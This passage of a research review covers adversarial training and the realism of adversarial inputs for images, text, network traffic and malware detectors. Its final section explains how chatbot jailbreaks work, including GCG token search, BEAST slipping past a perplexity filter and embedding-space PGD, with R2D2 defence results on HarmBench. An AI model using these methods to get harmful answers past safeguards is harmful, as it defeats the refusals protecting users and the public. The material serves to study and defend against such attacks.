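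The formula correctly predicted the loss for two settings left out of the fit, with FIDs of 1.76 and 14.26. It fitted poorly when the researchers included the worst images (FID 35.54), and they needed a more complicated formula to cover the whole range. Five of the seven settings used the same model, EDM, with different numbers of steps, so differences in FID mostly reflected how thoroughly that model had removed its noise. The relation between FID and loss may not hold for images with other faults. For example, Chen's optimised noise had a better FID than an equal number of real photographs, but it would presumably be useless as training data.

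The formulas also suggested that Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their amount of data. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points higher than theirs. Bartoldson and colleagues got their best result, 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy, from a larger network and 500 million training samples, with one real image for every seven generated ones. A network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

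### The predicted ceiling near 90%

Converted into robust accuracy, the formula levels off at about 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attack was changing what some of the images showed. To check, three of them and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network had got wrong.

They judged 727 of these images invalid, meaning too few of the four people could recognise the labelled class. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently turned one object into another. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

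Assuming people would classify all the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match is suggestive, but the ceiling is an extrapolation for networks, while the human figure comes from three researchers looking at images made to attack a single network. As Bartoldson and colleagues note, earlier work found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. Attacks on a more robust network might therefore produce more invalid images and lower the human figure.

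Preliminary results in the same paper suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches the network to keep its answer when the right answer has changed. Perturbations within the usual budget of 8/255 can thus sometimes change an image's correct label, at least when the network under attack is already robust.

### Current results and the loss of clean accuracy

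*RobustBench* remains the usual source for comparing these models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 adversarially trained models from it. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in this collection has 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% clean accuracy. It has the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, and its robust accuracy is only 1.6 points higher. The collection's CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024.

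*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent improvements from training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features, in addition to using its images.

Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy robust models lose. Papers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's for comparison. The last column below gives the average difference in clean accuracy from an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture, where available.

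| Benchmark and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

The CIFAR-100 difference is based on only ten models, and the L2 difference on nine. The averages also include early models trained without generated images.

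Generated images appear to considerably reduce the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a normally trained WRN-28-10 network had 96.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training without generated images lowered this to about 84.6%. With 20 million generated images and longer training, clean accuracy was 92.4%. That is still about twice as many errors on ordinary images as the normally trained network made, which could outweigh the gain in robustness for a system that is rarely attacked.

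### Computation and cheaper attacks

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step that uses a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training their best network on a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that reaching human-level robustness with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the high-end chips available in 2024.

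Training against one-step attacks such as FGSM takes much less compute than training against multi-step attacks, but it can fail even when clean accuracy stays high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at 12/255 had 80.2% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper's one-step method avoided this collapse and reached 32.1%. The method's measured robustness depended heavily on the attack used for testing. At 8/255, the method scored 51.3% against 50-step PGD but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

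### Changes the network did not train on

A network trained against small changes to every pixel may still fail on large changes to a few. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows one colour value in an image to change by 0.5, about 16 times the 8/255 limit. Wang and colleagues trained separate networks for the two budgets, and their main results give each network's robust accuracy only for the budget it trained on.

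*Auto-ART* (2026), which introduces an automated testing tool, attacked ten *RobustBench* models trained for the per-pixel budget under three distance measures: L∞, L2 and L1 (the sum of all the pixel changes). It reports that testing with several measures reveals worst-case failures that testing with one misses. *RobustBench* ranks models separately on common image corruptions, so a high place in its main rankings doesn't show how a model handles corruptions.

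### DILLEMA and its 20-point gain

Testers who use generative models retrain on a fixed set more often than they use adversarial training. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is an example of retraining on a fixed set. Its tool first describes a test image in words. A language model then picks details that can change without affecting the label, such as the weather or the colour of a bird, and rewrites the description. A diffusion model draws the new scene, following the outlines of the original image.

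Baresi and colleagues made 125,000 such images from ImageNet, five for each of 25,000 originals. ResNet18, a standard classifier, misclassified 5.26% of the original test images and 53.29% of the generated ones. They then retrained it for 90 epochs on the original training data plus the generated images, and report a 52.27% increase in accuracy on the generated tests and a 20.19% improvement on the original ones.

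The second figure can't be a gain in percentage points, because an error rate of 5.26% means 94.74% accuracy, and adding 20.19 points would give almost 115%. A relative increase of 20.19% would also put accuracy above 100%. The figures are possible if they are relative reductions in the error rate, which would fall from 5.26% to 4.20% on the original tests and from 53.29% to about 25.4% on the generated ones, but the paper doesn't describe them that way.

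The baseline is also surprising. A standard pre-trained ResNet18 has a top-1 accuracy of about 70% on ImageNet's validation images. A gain of 20 points would raise that to about 90%, close to the 91% that Bunzel lists as the best for any ordinary ImageNet model. A ResNet18 is very unlikely to reach 90%.

Baresi and colleagues don't describe a control network trained for another 90 epochs on the original images alone, or mention keeping any generated images back for scoring. Since the tool starts from existing test images, the retraining data may also have included altered copies of images in the original test suite, as in FuzzInsight.

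Their results for driving scenes are easier to interpret. The task was to label every pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and the score was the average overlap between the predicted and true regions. After retraining, the score rose from 85.32% to 88.76% on the original scenes and from 72.45% to 80.32% on the generated ones. These gains are plausible, but the paper again describes neither a control model given equal training nor a separate set of generated images for scoring.

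Baresi and colleagues asked people to check labels. In a random sample of 300 ImageNet images, 99.7% had kept their label, but among images that ResNet18 misclassified, only 82.7% were valid. These figures are hard to reconcile. If 53% of all images are misclassified and 17% of those are invalid, then at least 9% of all images should be invalid, not 0.3%. The raters may have been asked different questions about the two groups. In the driving scenes, pedestrians were still visible in only 11 of the 13 images on which the raters agreed, so retraining may sometimes have taught the network to detect pedestrians who were no longer there.

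### ARGUS and its control with real images

Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2025), in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation*, included a better control. Their tool, ARGUS, encodes a seed image and an image from another class as latent vectors, and mixes them:

z = λ · z_other + (1 − λ) · z_seed

With λ = 0.3, mixing a seed value of 2 with an other-class value of 6 gives 3.2. ARGUS then replaces each mixed vector with the closest entry in a learned list, and a decoder turns the result into an image.

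Duan and colleagues added 1,000 of these images to the training set and trained for ten more epochs. As a control, they did the same with 1,000 real images taken from the test set. The figures are accuracies on ordinary test images.

| Images added | MNIST (LeNet5) | CIFAR-10 (ResNet18) | ImageNet, 50 classes (ResNet50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 98.12% | 85.24% | 75.52% |
| 1,000 real images | 98.21% | 85.72% | 75.79% |
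| ARGUS, λ = 0.1 | 98.43% | 86.29% | 75.93% |
| ARGUS, λ = 0.2 | 99.28% | 87.46% | 76.21% |
| ARGUS, λ = 0.3 | 99.18% | 88.02% | 76.47% |

On CIFAR-10, the best ARGUS run scored 2.3 points higher than the control. The control had as many added images and trained under the same settings, so longer training can't explain the difference. The seeds came from the training set, which avoids the leak of test data into training that affects some other studies.

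The ImageNet result is much less certain. Fifty classes have only 2,500 validation images, so if those were the test set, removing 1,000 left 1,500 for scoring the control. The 0.68-point lead over the control would then amount to about ten images.

The CIFAR-10 network also had a lot of room to improve. Its accuracy before retraining was 85.24%, whereas Bunzel gives 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet18. Even the best retraining left it five points below Bunzel's figure. The experiment doesn't show whether ARGUS images would help a network that was already well trained.

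Duan and colleagues measured only clean accuracy after retraining. They didn't test the retrained networks on new ARGUS images or on any attack, so their results give no evidence that the networks became more robust.

On CIFAR-10, the generated images resembled their seeds less at λ = 0.3 than at λ = 0.1. Their structural similarity score, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.92 to 0.66, and ten student raters also found them less similar. Training on the λ = 0.3 images nevertheless gave the larger gain, perhaps because they were harder. ResNet18 misclassified 48% of them, compared with 29% at λ = 0.1. On all three datasets, keeping only the images most similar to their seeds would have given the smallest improvement.

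## Naturalness and retraining for text, network traffic and malware

Testers also attack and retrain models that classify reviews, monitor network traffic or scan programs for malicious code. The Inception Score and FID can't measure the naturalness of these inputs, because their features come from a classifier of photographs, which can't process a sentence or a program. Harel-Canada and colleagues thought the scores unsuitable even for handwritten digits. Replacing this classifier with another network solves only part of the problem, because text, traffic and programs follow discrete rules that a small numerical change can break.

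### Inputs that cannot exist

A picture is still a picture after a pixel changes from 0.40 to 0.41, but similarly small changes can make a record of network traffic impossible. For example, a record might list 4 connections, 600 bytes per connection and 2,400 bytes in total. An attack that changes each number independently might produce 4.1, 603 and 2,390. A model will accept these numbers and may misclassify the record, but a computer can't open 4.1 connections, and 4.1 × 603 is not 2,390.

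Security researchers call the lists of numbers that a model receives the feature space, and the real objects behind them the problem space. *Tarallo* (2025) points out that, for malware detectors, not every point in feature space corresponds to a working program. For example, a detector might record a 1 if a program uses a certain function and a 0 if it doesn't. An attack on the features can change the 1 to a 0, but to make the same change in a real program, an attacker would have to remove the function, and the program might then stop working.

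Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, and slightly changing that list usually produces one that doesn't match any word. Attacks on text therefore swap whole words or characters, and a single swap can change what a sentence means.

### Fréchet distances for sound and molecules

The Fréchet formula uses only the mean and covariance of features, so researchers can apply it to any data for which they have a suitable network. *Fréchet Audio Distance* (2018) takes its features from VGGish, a sound classifier, and compares a set of clips with a large collection of clean studio music. Chemists use the Fréchet ChemNet Distance to evaluate generated molecules, taking features from a network trained to predict how molecules behave in biological tests.

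These distances share FID's weaknesses. *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (2023) found that the audio distance generally falls as the number of samples grows, at different rates for different generators, and corrected this bias in much the same way as Chong and Forsyth had for FID. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) describes a kernel version that removes the bias, though small sets still give noisy results. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (2024) warns that the network must have been trained on sounds similar to those being evaluated.

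A tester could define a similar distance using a network trained on traffic or programs. But it would describe a whole set of inputs, so the result could be excellent even if a few of the programs didn't run.

### Perplexity, MAUVE and sentence similarity

Perplexity scores a single text. For n words, it is

exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability a language model gives to each word after seeing the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent text usually scores low, and jumbled or misspelled text scores high.

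A low perplexity doesn't show that the label is still correct. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that reads "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for supposed synonyms, replaced "hardly" with "just". Suppose a language model assigns "just" half the probability of "hardly" and leaves the probabilities of the other seven words unchanged. Perplexity then rises by a factor of 2^(1/8), or about 9%, but the review now describes the film as memorable. The classifier changed its answer from negative to positive, which was arguably right, but the attack counted this as a success. Retraining on the new sentence with its old label would train the classifier to treat "just memorable" as negative.

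*MAUVE* (2021) compares a set of machine-written texts with a set of human-written ones. It sorts both into clusters using features from a language model and measures how similarly the two sets are spread over the clusters. Swapping one word would usually leave a text in the same cluster, and MAUVE doesn't use labels, so it would probably miss the changed review.

Attack designers mostly rely on sentence similarity instead. An encoder network turns each text into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. These similarity scores match human ratings fairly well on standard tests, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 for two encoders that Morris and colleagues discuss. But the two versions of the film review share seven of their eight words, so they may get a high similarity score despite their opposite verdicts.

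The threshold also matters a great deal. TextFooler accepts a replacement word if the cosine between its vector and the original's is at least 0.5, an angle of up to 60 degrees. Morris and colleagues asked people which swaps preserve meaning and arrived at thresholds of 0.9 for words (26 degrees) and 0.98 for whole sentences.

### Constraint checks for traffic and programs

For traffic, testers can write the rules down and check each altered record against them. Some rules forbid changing a feature, or limit it to whole numbers or a certain range. Others link features, such as the rule that total bytes equal connections times bytes per connection. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some earlier methods ignored such mathematical links, and describes newer ones that group related features and recalculate the dependent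 ones after each change. At 600 bytes per connection, for example, raising the number of connections from 4 to 5 would raise the total from 2,400 to 3,000 bytes. *CaFA* (2025) uses database constraints, a more general alternative to rules that experts write for each field.

These checks can greatly reduce an attack's apparent strength. When *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) restricted attacks to permissible traffic, their severity fell by between 52.49% and 99.84% in most cases. A tester who skips the checks may therefore retrain mostly on inputs that nobody could send.

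Passing the check doesn't prove that an input is realistic, since the list of rules may be incomplete. Even with a complete list, passing would show only that the input is possible, not that it resembles ordinary traffic. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, altered traffic features without checking them against network protocols, and so presents the results as weaknesses of the model, not as evidence that the attacks would work on a real network.

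*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) lists four conditions for adversarial changes to programs. The attacker must be able to make the change, the program must still do what it did before, a person inspecting the program must find it plausible, and the change must survive any automatic clean-up before the detector runs. Automated tests can check whether the program still behaves as it did, but plausibility still requires human judgement.

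### Crowd workers and synonym swaps

Morris and colleagues set similar conditions for text. Depending on its purpose, an altered text may have to keep its meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original spelling and not look altered. They tested two synonym-swapping attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on film and business reviews. For each attack on each dataset, they showed Mechanical Turk workers 100 altered texts and collected ten answers per text.

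People rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues require. They warn against asking people how similar two texts are, because people tend to call texts with mostly the same words similar even when the meaning differs.

In a separate task, people saw original and TextFooler-altered sentences from film reviews and guessed which ones a computer had altered. They flagged 57% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals, for an accuracy of 69.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for half of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise found that texts from a range of attacks often read unnaturally or no longer fit their original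 label.

Morris and colleagues then ran TextFooler with the stricter thresholds and a grammar check. Average ratings for meaning rose to about 4, and people's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. But across the five datasets they used, the attack's success rate dropped from 85–95% to 5–15%.

They conclude that language models are fairly robust to synonym swaps that preserve meaning and grammar. The true success rate may be somewhat higher than 5% to 15%, because thresholds based on average ratings also reject some harmless swaps. Still, most of the original attack's apparent successes depended on its loose thresholds.

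They also retrained a BERT language model on the film reviews plus altered copies. TextFooler supplied 7,382 copies and the strict version only 825. They trained five models on each set, ran both attacks on them and found no significant change in robustness. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, had reported the same. TextFooler's inventors had reported an improvement, but Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs and suspect that the inventors trained only one model per dataset. Training on TextFooler's copies slightly lowered clean accuracy, while training on the strict ones slightly raised it. But there were only about a ninth as many strict copies, so the difference may not be due to their quality.

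### What 378 readers noticed

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 adults, 200 of them recruited through the paid survey site Prolific. They tested nine word-swapping attacks on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Of the earlier attack papers they reviewed, only six had checked both validity and naturalness with people, and five of those used fewer than ten participants.

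Each participant first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in mixed order. They labelled each text positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and picked out the changed words, knowing how many words had been changed. Finally, they compared those four texts with the originals. "Correct" in the table means that participants chose the original text's label.

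| Attack | Correct | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues stress that people gave 28% of the altered texts a different label. People also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points. The differences between attacks are more informative. BAE and CLARE choose replacement words with a language model trained to fill gaps in sentences. Their texts aroused less suspicion than those from most other attacks, but people labelled them hardly better than chance. A word that fits the gap well can still mean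 the opposite of the original, a weakness that perplexity shares.

Most of TextFooler's texts kept their label, although Morris and colleagues found that people doubted whether the texts kept their meaning. A review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. The label matters more when retraining a sentiment classifier, but retraining a translation system would require texts that keep their whole meaning.

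When participants knew how many words had changed, they identified 52% of the changed words. They suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated least clear and 26% of those they rated clearest. Changing more words also raised suspicion, but had no measurable effect on whether people gave the text its original label.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report two puzzling findings about grammar. People were less suspicious of altered texts with grammatical errors than of those without, and they noticed fewer errors when more words had changed, although a grammar checker found more. But the questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that it has no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting errors, both findings would be reversed and would make sense. The figures for individual attacks support this explanation. People reportedly found the most errors in CLARE's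 texts when they saw them alone and the fewest when they saw them beside the originals, while BERTAttack showed the opposite pattern. The study's conclusion that grammar doesn't affect naturalness is therefore doubtful.

### Newer checks on altered text

The survey's results may not apply to long documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people read research papers in which an attack had replaced some words with synonyms. They found the changes hard to detect even when they knew the paper had been altered.

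Small human evaluations are still common. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four people to judge labels, meaning and naturalness. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-written text, combined similarity scores and ratings from a language model with three annotators' judgments of 300 pairs of texts. At least 92% of the rewritten texts were fluent and still on topic. Staying on topic is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, since changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a film review changes the meaning but not the topic. It may be enough for testing these detectors, though, because the label depends on who wrote the text and not on the opinion it expresses.

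Language models could replace human judges, but the evidence is mixed. *YESciEval* (2025) broke the grammar of scientific answers and found that a small Llama model still rated them too highly. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed closely with people on the naturalness of altered program code, citing p-values below 0.05 in a Mann–Whitney test. However, a low p-value in that test normally indicates that two sets of ratings differ. The study also calculates correlations with human ratings, which are more suitable evidence.

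### Can unrealistic inputs protect against realistic attacks?

Realistic adversarial inputs can take far longer to generate than unrealistic ones. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) used text, botnet traffic and malware to test whether unrealistic inputs work just as well for retraining. For malware, PGD, which generates unrealistic inputs, took 0.002 seconds per input, while the realistic attack took about 45 seconds. Generating the 1,500 inputs they used for retraining would take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with the realistic attack.

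For text, the unrealistic attack was DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and the realistic ones were TextFooler and PWWS, which swap synonyms. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, for one epoch on ordinary text and four on altered text, with one altered copy of each input per epoch. These are the accuracies under attack:

| Dataset | Attack used for testing | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler |
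|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

Training on misspellings helped in every case, but it gave only between an eighth and just over half of the gain from TextFooler. The gap between the two was 24 points on offensive tweets, and training on misspellings for up to 20 epochs didn't close it. The paper gives 16.94 points as the largest gap, but that figure is for PWWS.

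The gain that Dyrmishi and colleagues found on film reviews seems to contradict Morris and colleagues, who used the same reviews and the same attack and found no gain. The results may differ because Morris and colleagues trained on a fixed set of altered texts, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues generated them in each epoch. The difference could also be chance, since Morris and colleagues found that results varied widely between runs, and Dyrmishi and colleagues give a single figure for each model.

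TextFooler's realism is also debatable. Dyrmishi and colleagues call it realistic because synonym swaps are supposed to meet the four conditions of Morris and colleagues, who had already shown that TextFooler often breaks them. But a proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful misspelled texts and only 7.3% of TextFooler's, so TextFooler is at least more realistic than the misspelling attack.

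### Botnet traffic

The detector in this experiment labels network traffic as normal or as coming from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The attacks try to get botnet traffic labeled as normal. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes one feature at a time and adjusts the related features to fit. All of its inputs satisfied the researchers' list of constraints, while none of PGD's did.

Despite this, training on PGD worked as well as training on FENCE. Without adversarial training, the detectors for three botnets correctly classified 0%, 85% and 71% of the traffic altered by FENCE. With either kind of adversarial training, all three reached 100%. (The paper's text gives slightly lower figures than its table.) Training on PGD also reduced performance on ordinary traffic less. For the Virut botnet, the ROC AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic,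 fell from 80.0 to 78.8 with PGD and to 71.9 with FENCE.

The attacks altered only botnet traffic, so a detector that labelled everything as botnet traffic would also score 100%. The ROC AUC wouldn't reveal a general shift towards that label, since it doesn't depend on the detector's cut-off. Less than 1% of the training traffic came from botnets, so with even a small rise in the false-alarm rate, false alarms could far outnumber real detections.

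### Windows malware

For malware, the researchers retrained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The realistic attack, AIMED, alters the program file itself and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works. The unrealistic attacks change only the features. They were PGD and a genetic algorithm called MoEvA2, which was run with and without constraints.

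| Retrained on | Inputs that satisfy the constraints | Accuracy against AIMED |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 76.25% |
| PGD | 0% | 76.83% |
| MoEvA2 without constraints | 2% | 75.35% |
| MoEvA2 with constraints | 100% | 75.75% |
| AIMED | 100% | 95.24% |

Only retraining on AIMED's inputs improved robustness. Retraining on four times as many inputs from the other attacks made no difference, even when all of them satisfied the constraints.

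PGD was also at a disadvantage because it needs a gradient to follow and a random forest has none. The researchers ran it against a neural network trained on the same data instead, so the resulting inputs may not have targeted the forest's weaknesses. AIMED had an advantage because it was also the attack used in the test. It changed 266 of the 24,222 features in every file, so the forest could have learned to recognise those changes without becoming harder to fool in other ways.

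### Direction and distance

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the three outcomes by how closely the unrealistic inputs resemble the realistic ones. They compare the direction of the two changes by their cosine, and their size by what they call aggressiveness:

aggressiveness = (distance from original to altered input) / (distance from original to nearest correctly classified input of the target class)

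If the nearest harmless program is 10 units away and an attack moves a malicious one by 2 units, its aggressiveness is 0.2.

| Case | Cosine | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Benefit of unrealistic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
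| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

These measures separate malware from the other two cases. PGD barely moved the malware's features, while AIMED moved them 42 times as far as the nearest harmless program. But they don't explain why protection was complete for botnets and only partial for text. Neris has a slightly lower cosine than either text dataset, and FENCE moved its inputs four times as far as PGD did.

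The researchers also observed that TextFooler's sentences were spread more widely through the model's internal representation than the misspelled ones, so training on misspellings left some areas uncovered. In the botnet experiments, PGD and FENCE both changed the same feature most, a count of bytes sent. A detector that learns not to rely on that feature becomes harder for both attacks to fool.

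Realism may not be the deciding factor, because the realistic training inputs in the text and malware experiments also came from the same kind of attack as the test inputs. Image models also gained most when the training and test generators made similar changes, whether or not the images looked natural. To separate the effect of realism from that of similarity, researchers would need to train on one realistic attack and test on another that works differently.

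### Two realistic attacks on Android malware

*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) made such a comparison for malware detectors. Retraining on changes to features alone again failed to protect against realistic attacks. Retraining on one realistic attack protected against only some of the others.

McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, provide more detailed figures for seven Android malware detectors. They compared two attacks that choose from the same list of changes, all of which keep a malicious app working. APG greedily picks changes for one app at a time, whereas REPLICANT learns a general strategy by trial and error. After 15 rounds of adversarial training, these were the average shares of malware that still escaped detection:

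| Trained against | Tested with REPLICANT | Tested with APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

The two attacks are equally realistic, but training on APG gave much weaker protection than training on REPLICANT. The difference was clearest in the random forest. After training on APG, it missed only 7.8% of the malware altered by APG but 77.4% of that altered by REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues explain that APG keeps returning to a small part of the list, while REPLICANT tries many different combinations as it learns. This fits the wider spread of TextFooler's sentences.

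Even REPLICANT's protection depended on training the detectors on the changes available to the attacker. Detectors trained on half of the possible changes missed 8.7% of the malware when the attacker was limited to that same half, but 91.3% when the attacker could use all of them.

Adversarial training also made the detectors worse on unaltered apps at first. Their average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month after training on REPLICANT. Over three years, however, the hardened detectors did slightly better on average than the originals, perhaps because training on altered malware helped them handle some of the changes in real malware.

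### Reducing the cost of realistic inputs

Generating realistic malware is still difficult. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports constant trouble getting the generators to work reliably, though adding correctly labelled samples to the training data lowered evasion rates.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes a faster approach. A defender can train on the features that a modified program would have, without building the working program that an attacker needs. The researchers therefore worked out which changes a real modification would cause in the reports that their detector reads, and made those changes directly. They estimate that a full adversarial training session with real program files would have taken about seven years on their equipment. Unlike PGD or MoEvA2, this method starts from changes that an attacker could make, so it may avoid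 the failure seen with Windows malware while keeping most of the time savings. Someone must still list those changes in advance, and the REPLICANT results show how quickly protection can disappear when an attacker finds others.

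## Adversarial training of language models

The text models discussed so far choose from a short list of labels, but a chatbot writes free-form answers. Its developers train it to refuse harmful requests. In a jailbreak, an attacker alters a harmful request so that the model answers it. The altered request is an adversarial input because the correct response is still a refusal. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer.

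### Searching over tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own list of numbers, called a word vector. An attacker can compute the gradient g of a loss with respect to a word vector, but still has to swap whole tokens.

HotFlip (2018), which *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) lists among the early attacks of this kind, uses the gradient to estimate what a swap would do:

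change in loss ≈ (v_new − v_old) · g

Suppose word vectors have two numbers and the loss measures how improbable the model finds the harmful answer. The current token has the vector (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient is (1, −2). Swapping in a token at (0.1, 0.9) should change the loss by −0.9, and a token at (0.6, 0.4) by +0.6, so the attacker prefers the first. This estimate gets less reliable as the distance between the old and new vectors grows. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known attack of this type on chatbots, therefore uses it only to shortlist candidates. It then runs the model on them, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats.

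The search usually produces unreadable text, because the loss depends only on the model's answer, not on grammar or meaning, and most strings of tokens are gibberish. A perplexity filter can catch such text, but the search can evade the filter. The attack BEAST picks its tokens from those to which a language model assigns high probability, and Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* that its texts got past a perplexity filter they had built.

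### Changing the word vectors directly

An attacker who can run the model's own code can use PGD to change the word vectors directly, as if they were pixels. In the example, one step of 0.1 against the sign of the gradient moves the vector to (0.1, 0.6) and lowers the loss by about 0.3. No token has this vector, so no user could type the perturbed input and perplexity can't score it. The nearest token is the original one, so rounding to the nearest token would undo the attack.

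Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs activations in the network's later layers. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) treats perturbing word vectors as a special case of LAT.

### R2D2 and its pool of prompts

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful requests and an adversarial training method, R2D2. Running the GCG attack in full takes about 20 minutes per prompt on a model with 7 billion weights. If R2D2 had run GCG from scratch on eight prompts at each of its 500 training steps, the attacks alone would have taken about 1,300 hours on one high-end chip.

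R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 optimised prompts. At each step it draws eight of them, improves them with five rounds of GCG against the current model, and trains on the result. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool, so that the prompts stay varied. Training took 16 hours on eight A100 chips, or 128 chip-hours. The loss for an optimised prompt x′ is

−log(1 − P(harmful answer | x′)) − log P(refusal | x′) + loss on ordinary conversations

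The first two terms push the model away from the harmful answer and towards a fixed refusal. The third is meant to keep the model useful.

Mazeika and colleagues started from the base model Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base. These are attack success rates on HarmBench's 400 text requests, as judged by a classifier:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
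|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 65.8% | 14.2% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAP (persuasive paraphrases) | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP (similar to PAIR, with a branching search) | 66.5% | 60.8% |

R2D2 lowered every attack success rate, but it did little against PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues note that the gains are smallest for attacks unlike GCG, and they suggest training on several different attacks.

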